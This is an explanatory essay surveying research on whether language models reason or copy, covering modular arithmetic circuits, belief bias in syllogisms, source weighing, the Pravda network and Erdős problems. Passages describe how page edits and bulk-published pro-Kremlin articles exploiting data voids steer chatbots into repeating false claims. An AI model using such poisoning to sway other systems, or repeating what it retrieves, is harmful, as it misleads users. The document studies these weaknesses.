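For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37 modulo 113. On the circle for k = 14, and ignoring complete turns, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 50 is at 22/113. Together they make 66/113, which is exactly where 37 is. The network described in the paper uses five circles, and the table shows the score that each contributes for three possible answers. (It assumes that all five count equally, whereas the network gives some of them more weight.)

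| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |

One circle would not be enough for a reliable answer, because 45 scores almost exactly as well as 37 on the first circle. Only the other circles separate the two numbers clearly.

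Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation to confirm that the network works this way. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been adding noise. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

The network first memorized the training sums and got nearly all the new ones wrong. During the next 8,000 or so passes through the data, its loss on both the training sums and the new ones hardly changed, but inside the network the circular method was gradually replacing the memorized answers. Its accuracy on new sums rose only after that, to nearly 100 per cent. Kambhampati's point that you can't tell from the loss what a network has learned applies here, since the training loss was as low when the network had memorized the sums as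 when it had learned a general method.

The change depended on *weight decay*, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters. The circular method needs smaller parameters than memorizing each sum separately, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks memorized the training sums and never learned to solve new ones.

This network was trained on a single exercise, with clean data that it went through thousands of times. A language model has far less opportunity to perfect any one procedure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this use of waves is specific to modular addition, though *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in another type of network trained on the same task.

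Something similar occurs in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it advances. They propose that the models add two numbers by rotating positions on this curve, much as the small network does. Claude's rule for last digits is also a form of modular addition, with 10 in place of 113.

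## Judging syllogisms whose conclusions are believable or unbelievable

Logic works the same way whatever the subject, just as addition does whether the numbers stand for pears or people. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can have false premises. For example, "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid. Whales don't walk, but they would if both premises were true.

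Asking language models to judge arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions directly tests the claim that they can't judge whether a conclusion follows. These tests usually use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and three terms. The table has four examples from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) and one in made-up words from *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022). It compares judging by familiarity, which means accepting any conclusion that sounds true, with judging by logic.

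| Premises | Conclusion | Judge of familiarity | Judge of logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds have feathers; robins are birds | Robins have feathers | Valid | Valid |
| All mammals walk; whales are mammals | Whales walk | Invalid | Valid |
| All flowers need water; roses need water | Roses are flowers | Valid | Invalid |
| All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen | Mice are insects | Invalid | Invalid |
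| All zoct are spuff; all spuff are thrund | All zoct are thrund | Has to guess | Valid |

The argument about roses is invalid because many things that need water aren't flowers. The two judges disagree only about the whales and the roses, so we can't tell from a model's score on the robins and mice which judge the model resembles.

### Early models and people on the same problems

In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. It is one of several *content effects*, in which the subject of a problem changes how well people reason about it.

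Dasgupta and colleagues found a strong belief bias in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues expanded the study in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024), adding four more models and giving the same problems to people recruited online. They wrote new syllogisms, in case the models had seen the old ones in training. Each of the twelve groups of four syllogisms used the same three terms in valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to "The argument is valid" and "The argument is invalid".

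The published regressions imply the accuracies below for three of the models. The last two columns come from a simple calculation. Suppose that a model answers by belief in a share *b* of cases, by logic in a share *l*, and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

b + l + (1 − b − l)/2 when belief and logic agree

l + (1 − b − l)/2 when they conflict

Subtracting the second from the first gives *b*, and adding them and subtracting 1 gives *l*.

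| Model | Correct when belief and logic agree | Correct when they conflict | Implied *b* | Implied *l* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 58% | 13% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 42% | 42% |

The calculation is crude, since belief and logic may both affect a single answer, but it shows why belief bias is not evidence that logic is absent. Flan-PaLM 2 was right only half the time when belief and logic conflicted, but a model that was only guessing would not have scored 92 per cent on the other problems. PaLM 2-M is closer to the critics' description, because it did much worse than chance when the logical answer was hard to believe.

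Both people and the models tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the judgments of most people and the stronger models depended more on whether it followed. Syllogisms that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for the models. Since people show belief bias too, the bias isn't enough to show that models can't reason at all.

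The format of the question greatly affected the results, so a model that does poorly in one format may still show the ability in another. In the 2022 version, Chinchilla had to complete sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are", and it scored at or below chance when the correct ending was unbelievable. In the later version, the prompt included instructions and both possible endings, and the models were nearly always right, with no significant effect of belief. Chinchilla also showed less bias when it had to pick a syllogism's valid conclusion from a list of all possible conclusions.

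Lampinen and colleagues also used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. The models generally did better than the people, and both did better when the rule was realistic, such as "skydiving clients must have a parachute".

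The researchers then shuffled the parts of the realistic rules to make new ones, such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute." That rule must be rare in text, but the models still scored well above chance. Their scores fell to about chance when a rule contradicted expectations outright, for example by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit. So these models handled unfamiliar rules much better than rules that conflicted with what they had learned.

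### Conclusions that a model already accepts

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), McKenna and colleagues looked for the same problem in more ordinary sentences. They asked models whether one statement entails another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

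As a control, they replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one, so that the premise might become "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion no longer follows, but its truth is unchanged. They also asked the models separately whether each conclusion was true. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly label a conclusion as entailed by a random premise if it had labelled that conclusion true, and GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely.

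McKenna and colleagues describe such conclusions as "attested" in the training data. But they did not search the data for these conclusions, so their measure captures what a model accepts as true, not how often it appears in the training data. A fact the model learned from a single document would count as much as one repeated in thousands.

A second control changed the names in the sentences without changing the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if Helsinki and Granny Smith apples replace India and rice. A model that judged only the logic would therefore have given the same answers whatever the names. GPT-3.5 recognised 92 per cent of the true entailments with the original names, 55 per cent with other names that are common in news text, 67 per cent with rare names, and 76 per cent with placeholders such as "location X".

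The study also found an effect of word frequency itself. Specific words are usually rarer than general ones, and specific statements tend to entail general ones. For example, someone who sprints also runs. A model could therefore do fairly well by predicting entailment whenever the premise uses a rarer phrase than the conclusion. To test this, the researchers used random premises, replaced the names with placeholders, and took phrase frequencies from Google's collection of digitised books. The models were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to wrongly predict entailment when the premise had the rarer phrase.

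This is good evidence for a version of the frequency claim, although the rule compares the frequencies of two phrases rather than picking the most common answer. LLaMA-65B had no post-training, so the bias must come from pretraining. However, all the models in the main experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and they did so badly without worked examples that every prompt had to include four.

### Near-perfect scores in 2025

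Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 newer models. They started with 40 arguments, adapted from psychology studies, and made three variants of each by replacing the terms with made-up words, reversing the order of the premises, or both. Each model answered in a single word, under four kinds of prompt and at three temperatures. The table shows some of the averages.

| Model | All syllogisms | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
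|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 85.3% | 53.6% |

The best models had almost no belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same verdict on an argument and its made-up version 99 per cent of the time. At least for syllogisms, these models can tell whether a conclusion follows, contrary to the common claim that models can't.

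The averages for the weaker models are misleading. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions in made-up words as unbelievable, so they put valid arguments about blargs and zimons in the group where belief and logic conflict. Their totals imply that this group contains 58 valid arguments and 20 invalid ones, while the other contains 18 valid and 64 invalid. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would score 78 per cent when belief and logic supposedly agree and 26 per cent when they conflict, so it would seem to have a large belief bias even though it ignored what the arguments said.

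Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted only 43 per cent of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If it had accepted arguments at those rates regardless of content, it would have scored about 87 and 57 per cent in the two groups, almost exactly its real scores. Its apparent bias is therefore a general tendency to call arguments invalid. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B gives 81 and 58 per cent, so the believability of the conclusions probably does explain some of the gap between its scores.

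### With and without written steps

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a better-balanced set of 1,280 syllogisms that covers every possible pair of premises and has equal numbers of believable and unbelievable conclusions. They tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, first asking for an immediate answer and then for a chain of thought. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models on held-out problems.

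| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| All | 81.6% | 94.6% | 86.5% | 96.7% |

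Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, Qwen2.5-32B was 35 percentage points more accurate when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted if it answered immediately, and about 10 points more accurate if it wrote out steps. For Qwen3-14B, which can produce long reasoning before it answers, the difference fell from 21 points to less than 2. Across all ten models, writing out steps significantly reduced the effect.

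Writing out reasoning steps doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought frequently had the same belief bias as immediate answers, even though the prompt told the models to ignore whether the statements were plausible. The steps looked logical but justified whichever verdict matched everyday knowledge. The researchers capped each answer at 512 tokens, far less than reasoning models often use. Their result is compatible with the finding that written steps can help, since Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 13 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions after writing out its steps.

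### Validity and truth inside the network

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity just before it answered "valid", did the same for "invalid", and took the difference. This difference is a list of numbers representing a direction, and adding it to the model's activity pushes the answer towards "valid". They found a second direction the same way by asking the models whether single statements were true or false.

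The directions for validity and truth were similar, scoring between 0.48 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for two unrelated judgements were much less similar to the one for validity. Adding or subtracting the truth direction while a model was judging validity often flipped its verdict. Models whose validity and truth directions were more alike tended to have a stronger belief bias.

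This can't be the whole explanation, because having the model write out its steps greatly reduced the bias, but the directions were about as similar with the steps as without them. The researchers measured activity only at the last moment before the verdict, so they could have missed whatever the written steps changed earlier.

They then tried to remove the bias by pushing the network's activity away from the pattern typical of judging truth and towards the one typical of judging validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the advantage from belief fell from 35 points to 7, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model's errors therefore depended much less on belief but were almost as frequent.

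Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) traced the parts of a network that carry out syllogistic reasoning. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that they found a circuit for the reasoning itself, and that belief bias enters from additional attention heads (components that pass information between words). If this is right, the network has a procedure for syllogistic reasoning, and belief interferes with it.

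It is less clear why belief interferes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the faulty inferences people make in writing, or may learn that believable statements are more likely to appear, because most text is believable. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that most valid arguments in the corpus also have true premises, so models encounter few examples that separate validity from truth. If either explanation is right, the bias comes from what is common in the training data. Nobody has yet tested them by changing the data and retraining a model.

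### A competition to separate form from content

The 2026 edition of SemEval, a recurring competition in language technology, included a task on this problem. One part used 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Other parts covered 12 languages and added irrelevant premises, as Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) explain in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Systems scored higher for accuracy and lower if believability influenced their answers.

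Many entries used small models and tried to make up for their weaknesses. Shaikh and colleagues trained theirs on syllogisms generated by rules, with an explicit penalty for belief bias. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) combined ordinary language with logical notation, which significantly lowered the bias, but its best model scored only 27.8 per cent.

That score is not an accuracy figure. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that the ranking formula could heavily penalise a system with high accuracy and little bias, because the formula was so sensitive and the sample so small. It also found that Qwen3 4B was poor at syllogisms and strongly influenced by whether the conclusion was believable. The model was more useful when it only translated the arguments into formulas and a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, judged whether they were valid.

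The translation worked better in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics that is common in training data, than in the prover's own syntax. The familiar notation helped even though the logic stayed the same, much as GPT-4 did better with common ciphers than with rare ones.

### Why syllogisms are a narrow test

A perfect score on syllogisms doesn't show that a model can reason in general, because there are so few forms to learn. Each premise uses "all", "no", "some" or "some … not" and can mention its two terms in either order, which makes eight kinds of premise. There are therefore 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of premises, of which 27 lead to a valid conclusion. Logic textbooks have listed the valid forms for centuries. A model could memorize the list and apply it to any terms, real or invented, without being able to assess any other kind of argument.

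Such a model would still judge by form, so it would be a counterexample to the claim that models judge syllogisms by how familiar their conclusions sound. But it would fit the copying claim if a pattern can be a template with slots for the terms.

Longer arguments would be harder to handle in this way. A chain of ten premises of the same eight kinds has 8¹⁰ possible forms, or about a billion, and no textbook lists those. A model would have to combine the premises a few at a time and keep track of what it had established. SemEval's problems with irrelevant premises are easier, since a model that ignores those premises is left with an ordinary syllogism.

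Poddar and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to statements with nested quantifiers, such as "every student admires some teacher", or to arguments about what is possible or necessary. As evidence of belief bias beyond syllogisms, Bertolazzi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Balappanawar and others that found content effects across several rules of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if", "and" and "or".

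## Weighing conflicting sources and opposing arguments

Few real arguments are as clear-cut as a syllogism, whose conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't. Someone who looks up whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer will find a large study that links the two, regulators who permit aspartame, and an industry association that disputes the evidence against it. The reader has to weigh these sources, and so does a language model that searches the web before answering.

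When sources conflict, a model that only repeats what is most common should give the answer that most of them give. Researchers have tested this, along with the effects of wording and authority, by changing the texts in a model's prompt and checking whether its answer changes.

### Edits that changed a model's verdict

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether electric cars are really green, and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and asked for a one-word answer.

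A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and tested every pair in both orders, because models can favour a text for its position.

The researchers then edited the "yes" passages in ten ways and compared the effects with that of a harmless addition, "Thanks for reading!" Four edits tied the passage more closely to the question by adding keywords, rewriting the text around the question, inserting a sentence that stated the answer outright, or putting a line at the top naming the question the text was about. All four raised the win rate substantially. The other six added scientific references, an author's contact details or further information, or made the text more confident, technical or objective. These made no difference or lowered the win rate.

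So relevance affected these models' answers more than the signs of credibility that people look for. That is a weakness in a system that reads the open web, since anyone can make a page look more relevant by adding a line to the top. But it doesn't show that the models ignored reasons. The instructions for most of the style edits were to leave the content alone, and no edit replaced a good argument with a bad one. A language model also wrote the references, which were probably often fictitious, so a reader who ignored them would have lost nothing. Preferring a text that answers the question is reasonable when the only alternative barely addresses it.

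Many of the questions also have no single correct answer. For example, coral snakes live in Africa only if the term includes Old World species as well as American ones. The experiment therefore measured what influenced the models' answers, not how often those answers were correct. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate a passage's credibility from one to five, the ratings had little to do with which passages the models' answers followed.

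### Many copies against one good source

Each side had only one passage in those contests, so they could not test the effect of having more passages on one side. Schuster and colleagues, whose 2026 study found that models favour institutional sources, did test this. They took made-up people, buildings and companies from an existing data set and altered one detail at a time, such as a date of birth. They then gave 13 open models the original and altered versions as two conflicting tables. Because the facts were fictitious, the models could not have learned the answer in training.

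The researchers measured the effect of a source by how much naming it changed the model's answer:

preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

If adding sources raises the probability a model gives the government's version from 50 to 60 per cent, its preference for the government is 10 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models ranked governments and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

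The researchers then set one government source against two messages from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

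A second source should add weight to a claim only if it isn't a copy of the first. Suppose a government register is right 80 per cent of the time and a social media user 60 per cent, and there are only two possible answers. If one user contradicts the register, the odds are 4 to 1.5 in the register's favour, so it has a 73 per cent chance of being right. A second user who independently agrees with the first lowers this to 64 per cent, and it takes four such users to outweigh the register. If the second user's message only repeats the first, the chance should stay at 73 per cent.

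The models responded almost as strongly to a copy of a table as to a second table from another user. They responded only weakly when a second user was named but no second table was added. This is good evidence that repetition in the prompt influences models, but it doesn't show the same for repetition in the training data. Explicitly telling the models to judge the sources and disregard repetition weakened the effect but often didn't restore the original ranking.

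Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, and also told it to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell by almost four fifths, even for kinds of source that were not in the training, so it seems that training can change the bias.

None of the 13 models is a leading commercial one, and all of them had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Writing out reasoning steps reduced belief bias in syllogisms and might help here too, but Schuster and colleagues did not test that. When they added "Can't be answered" as a third option, most of the models still usually chose one of the other two, although nothing in the prompt could settle the matter. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports a related problem, in which a model's confidence did not properly reflect how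 unreliable the evidence was.

### Judging a debate between two models

Both experiments changed how a claim was presented. A debate is a better test of whether reasons matter, because each side gets the same space to argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a science fiction story. The debaters could read the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge could not.

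Each debater made three statements of up to 150 words over three rounds. A program marked the debaters' quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. For comparison, they tried a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. The table shows how often the judge chose correctly between the two answers.

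| What the judge had | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

The 48 per cent in the first row is no better than guessing, so the model could not answer from memory. In the debates, both answers were defended at equal length, so counting how often each came up would not have helped much either. The rise to 76 per cent must come from something in the arguments. This is evidence against the claim that a model cannot tell which of two arguments is better, although the model may have used simple cues, such as which side had more verified quotations.

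The model, acting as judge, was right only slightly more than 50 per cent of the time, which is what it would have scored by believing every adviser. With no opponent to expose a misleading case, it was bad at deciding whether to believe what it read. A chatbot is in the same position when its search turns up only one side.

The researchers made the arguments more persuasive by having a model write up to 16 versions of each and selecting the one another model found most convincing. This made the judge less accurate when there was a single adviser, because it helped advisers defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one. In debates, the judge became more accurate because debaters defending the right answer benefited more.

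The wrong side still won about a quarter of the debates before the model judge. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had misjudged and found that the usual cause was a weak case for the right answer, often with badly chosen quotations. The model judges were also biased towards arguments in a particular position in the transcript and towards longer arguments, so the researchers ran each debate in both orders and limited its length.

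The result depends heavily on the verified quotations. The researchers point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. A 2023 study with similar questions found no benefit when language models debated. The judge models in the 2024 study, the best of which was GPT-4 Turbo, are also several generations old.

### The Pravda network

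The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper of that name, is a large-scale attempt to exploit repetition by publishing pro-Kremlin articles in bulk across many websites. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the network then had about 150 sites and wrote nothing itself, taking its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read the sites, and the German broadcaster DW reports that some had only about 1,000 visitors a month.

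In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argue that the Pravda network is writing for chatbots. They put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, using three prompts per claim, for a total of 450 responses. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in about 34 per cent of responses, refuted it in 48 per cent and gave no answer in 18 per cent.

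About seven weeks later, a second team, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), published a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini.

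The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, so a chatbot had to contradict the user's premise to answer correctly. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no" and list its sources. They also included broad questions that the press had covered thoroughly, and they tested fewer chatbots.

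Timing may have mattered too. NewsGuard's report was widely quoted, so by late April anyone who searched for the claims it listed could find a page that debunked them. In November 2025, an author at the Australian university UTS (2025) tried two of the claims on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots dismissed them and linked to fact-checkers.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as false. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with a breakdown that lists refutations separately, but outsiders would need the full set of answers to settle it.

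### Flooding or gaps in coverage

The Harvard journal's study blames *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. It bases this conclusion on which questions led chatbots to cite the network's sites.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's report | "Did an official from Zelensky's Defense Ministry steal $46 million?" | 160 | 14 |
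| Narrow, from Pravda stories | "Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile?" | 160 | 20 |

Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. About ten others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

The researchers argue that successful flooding would have affected answers to every kind of question. But this evidence doesn't distinguish their explanation from the frequency claim as clearly as they suggest, because a chatbot that followed the majority of pages would also be right on a broad question and wrong about an invented missile strike. The world's press probably outnumbers the network's articles on a broad question, but the network may have published the only articles about the invented strike.

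To tell the two apart, researchers would need topics with a few good sources and many copies, as in the experiment with the government source. The national security site Lawfare argues that flooding and data voids work together, since a campaign can repeat an unusual phrase across fringe sites until a search for it finds little else. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target gaps this way but doubt that this one does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the topic.

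### Training data and live search

The network's articles could influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer might include them in the training data, and they would then affect the model even when it is offline. Or the chatbot might find them through a web search and read them in its prompt, even if the model was never trained on them. People who speak of "grooming" language models often mean training, but most of the evidence concerns web search.

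In the Harvard journal's study, 34 answers cited the network and linked to its pages. Copilot produced 28 of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 and then began citing its posts on VK, a Russian social network. Copilot can't have stopped completely, since those 28 answers date from April. But if a chatbot's sources change within weeks, it must be finding them through search.

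Sadeghi gives a similar explanation for a general rise in false answers that NewsGuard recorded later in 2025. According to the Ukrainian site Mezha, she said that chatbots used to decline some questions about the news but now search the web for an answer. NewsGuard found that the rate of false answers at that time ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for Inflection's Pi.

The network may still have reached some training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as references, and developers often train on Wikipedia. At an average of 700 tokens each, 3.6 million articles would total about 2.5 billion tokens, equal to about 1/6,000 of the tokens used to train Llama 3. That is a small share of a corpus, but the articles could supply most of its text about an invented laboratory. Asking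 the same questions with search switched off would show whether a model had learned such claims, but Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary websites because they wanted the answers users get.

### Audits in 2026

The network has grown, and Pplware's Portuguese report *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* puts it at 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025. The report also describes a new NewsGuard test from January 2026. Two other organisations have since published audits of Russian claims more generally. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) summarises one by the British think tank Demos, which covered claims from a foundation created by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

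| Audit | Subject | Share of answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five false claims from the Pravda network | About half |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from Prigozhin's foundation | About one in six |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |

The rise from a third to a half in NewsGuard's figures is weak evidence of a trend, because the new test used five claims instead of 15. In the same month, 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news in general a little more than 28 per cent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

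GDI's figure is the highest because its researchers looked for topics that the mainstream press had not covered and counted contested claims as well as false ones. It is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet such an answer, but it shows that a model from 2026 can still accept claims uncritically when it finds only one side, much as the judge in the debate experiment did with a single adviser. By contrast, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that when the German broadcaster NDR tested chatbots with 30 queries, they named the network as a source in only two, although the network's German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

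Pplware reports that, according to Chine Labbé of NewsGuard, chatbots favour the most widespread information, so if more of the content agrees with the Kremlin, they will give that answer. A test described in the same article complicates this claim. Journalists at France 24 asked Copilot about a false story that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

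If Copilot had followed the majority of everything written on the subject, it should have given the same answer in all five languages. Its answers are consistent with relying on the pages it finds in the language of the question, and Labbé says that chatbots are less likely to repeat false stories in the most widely spoken languages. A single well-placed correction in Finnish might therefore do more good than many more in English, though the journalists did not test that.

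## Solving mathematical problems with no published solution

A language model that solves an open mathematical problem cannot have copied the solution, because none has been published. By contrast, it can answer a question about the news by repeating a web page. Solving an open problem could therefore be the best evidence against the claim that models only repeat their training data, but only if the problem really is open, and people have mistaken solved problems for open ones before.

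### Solutions that were already in print

GPT-5 found published solutions to Erdős problems that were marked as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. The site lists problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of them before he died in 1996. Bloom marks a problem as open when he knows of no paper that solves it, and he did not know about the papers GPT-5 found. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* Weil deleted the post.

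GPT-5 had retrieved the solutions, though not by matching words. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the researchers asked it to find a solution to every problem that Bloom listed as open. Bloom's numbering dates only from 2024, so older papers don't use it, and GPT-5 had to recognise each problem from its statement, sometimes in papers from another field. A model that gave the most common answer would probably have said that the problems were unsolved.

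The same confusion arose in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 had been open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods. An overlooked solution could explain any result of this kind, but this is less likely if many specialists have worked on the problem.

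### The unit-distance conjecture

Specialists had worked on one of Erdős's problems for 80 years. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős found a better arrangement by using a longer distance within the grid. Away from the edges, a grid point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the whole grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances of 5 into distances of 1. Larger grids contain distances that arise in more ways, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but very slowly. The total is about

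n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, a large enough set of points would always have fewer than n^1.01 pairs.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The new arrangement gives more pairs than the grid only for enormous n, but that is enough to disprove the conjecture.

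The construction starts from the same grid. Each grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Dividing such a number by its mirror image gives a point exactly 1 from zero. For example,

(2 + i) ÷ (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) ÷ 5

which is the point (0.6, 0.8). Adding this number to any point moves it by exactly 1. A number system with many such numbers can therefore give every point many neighbours at distance 1.

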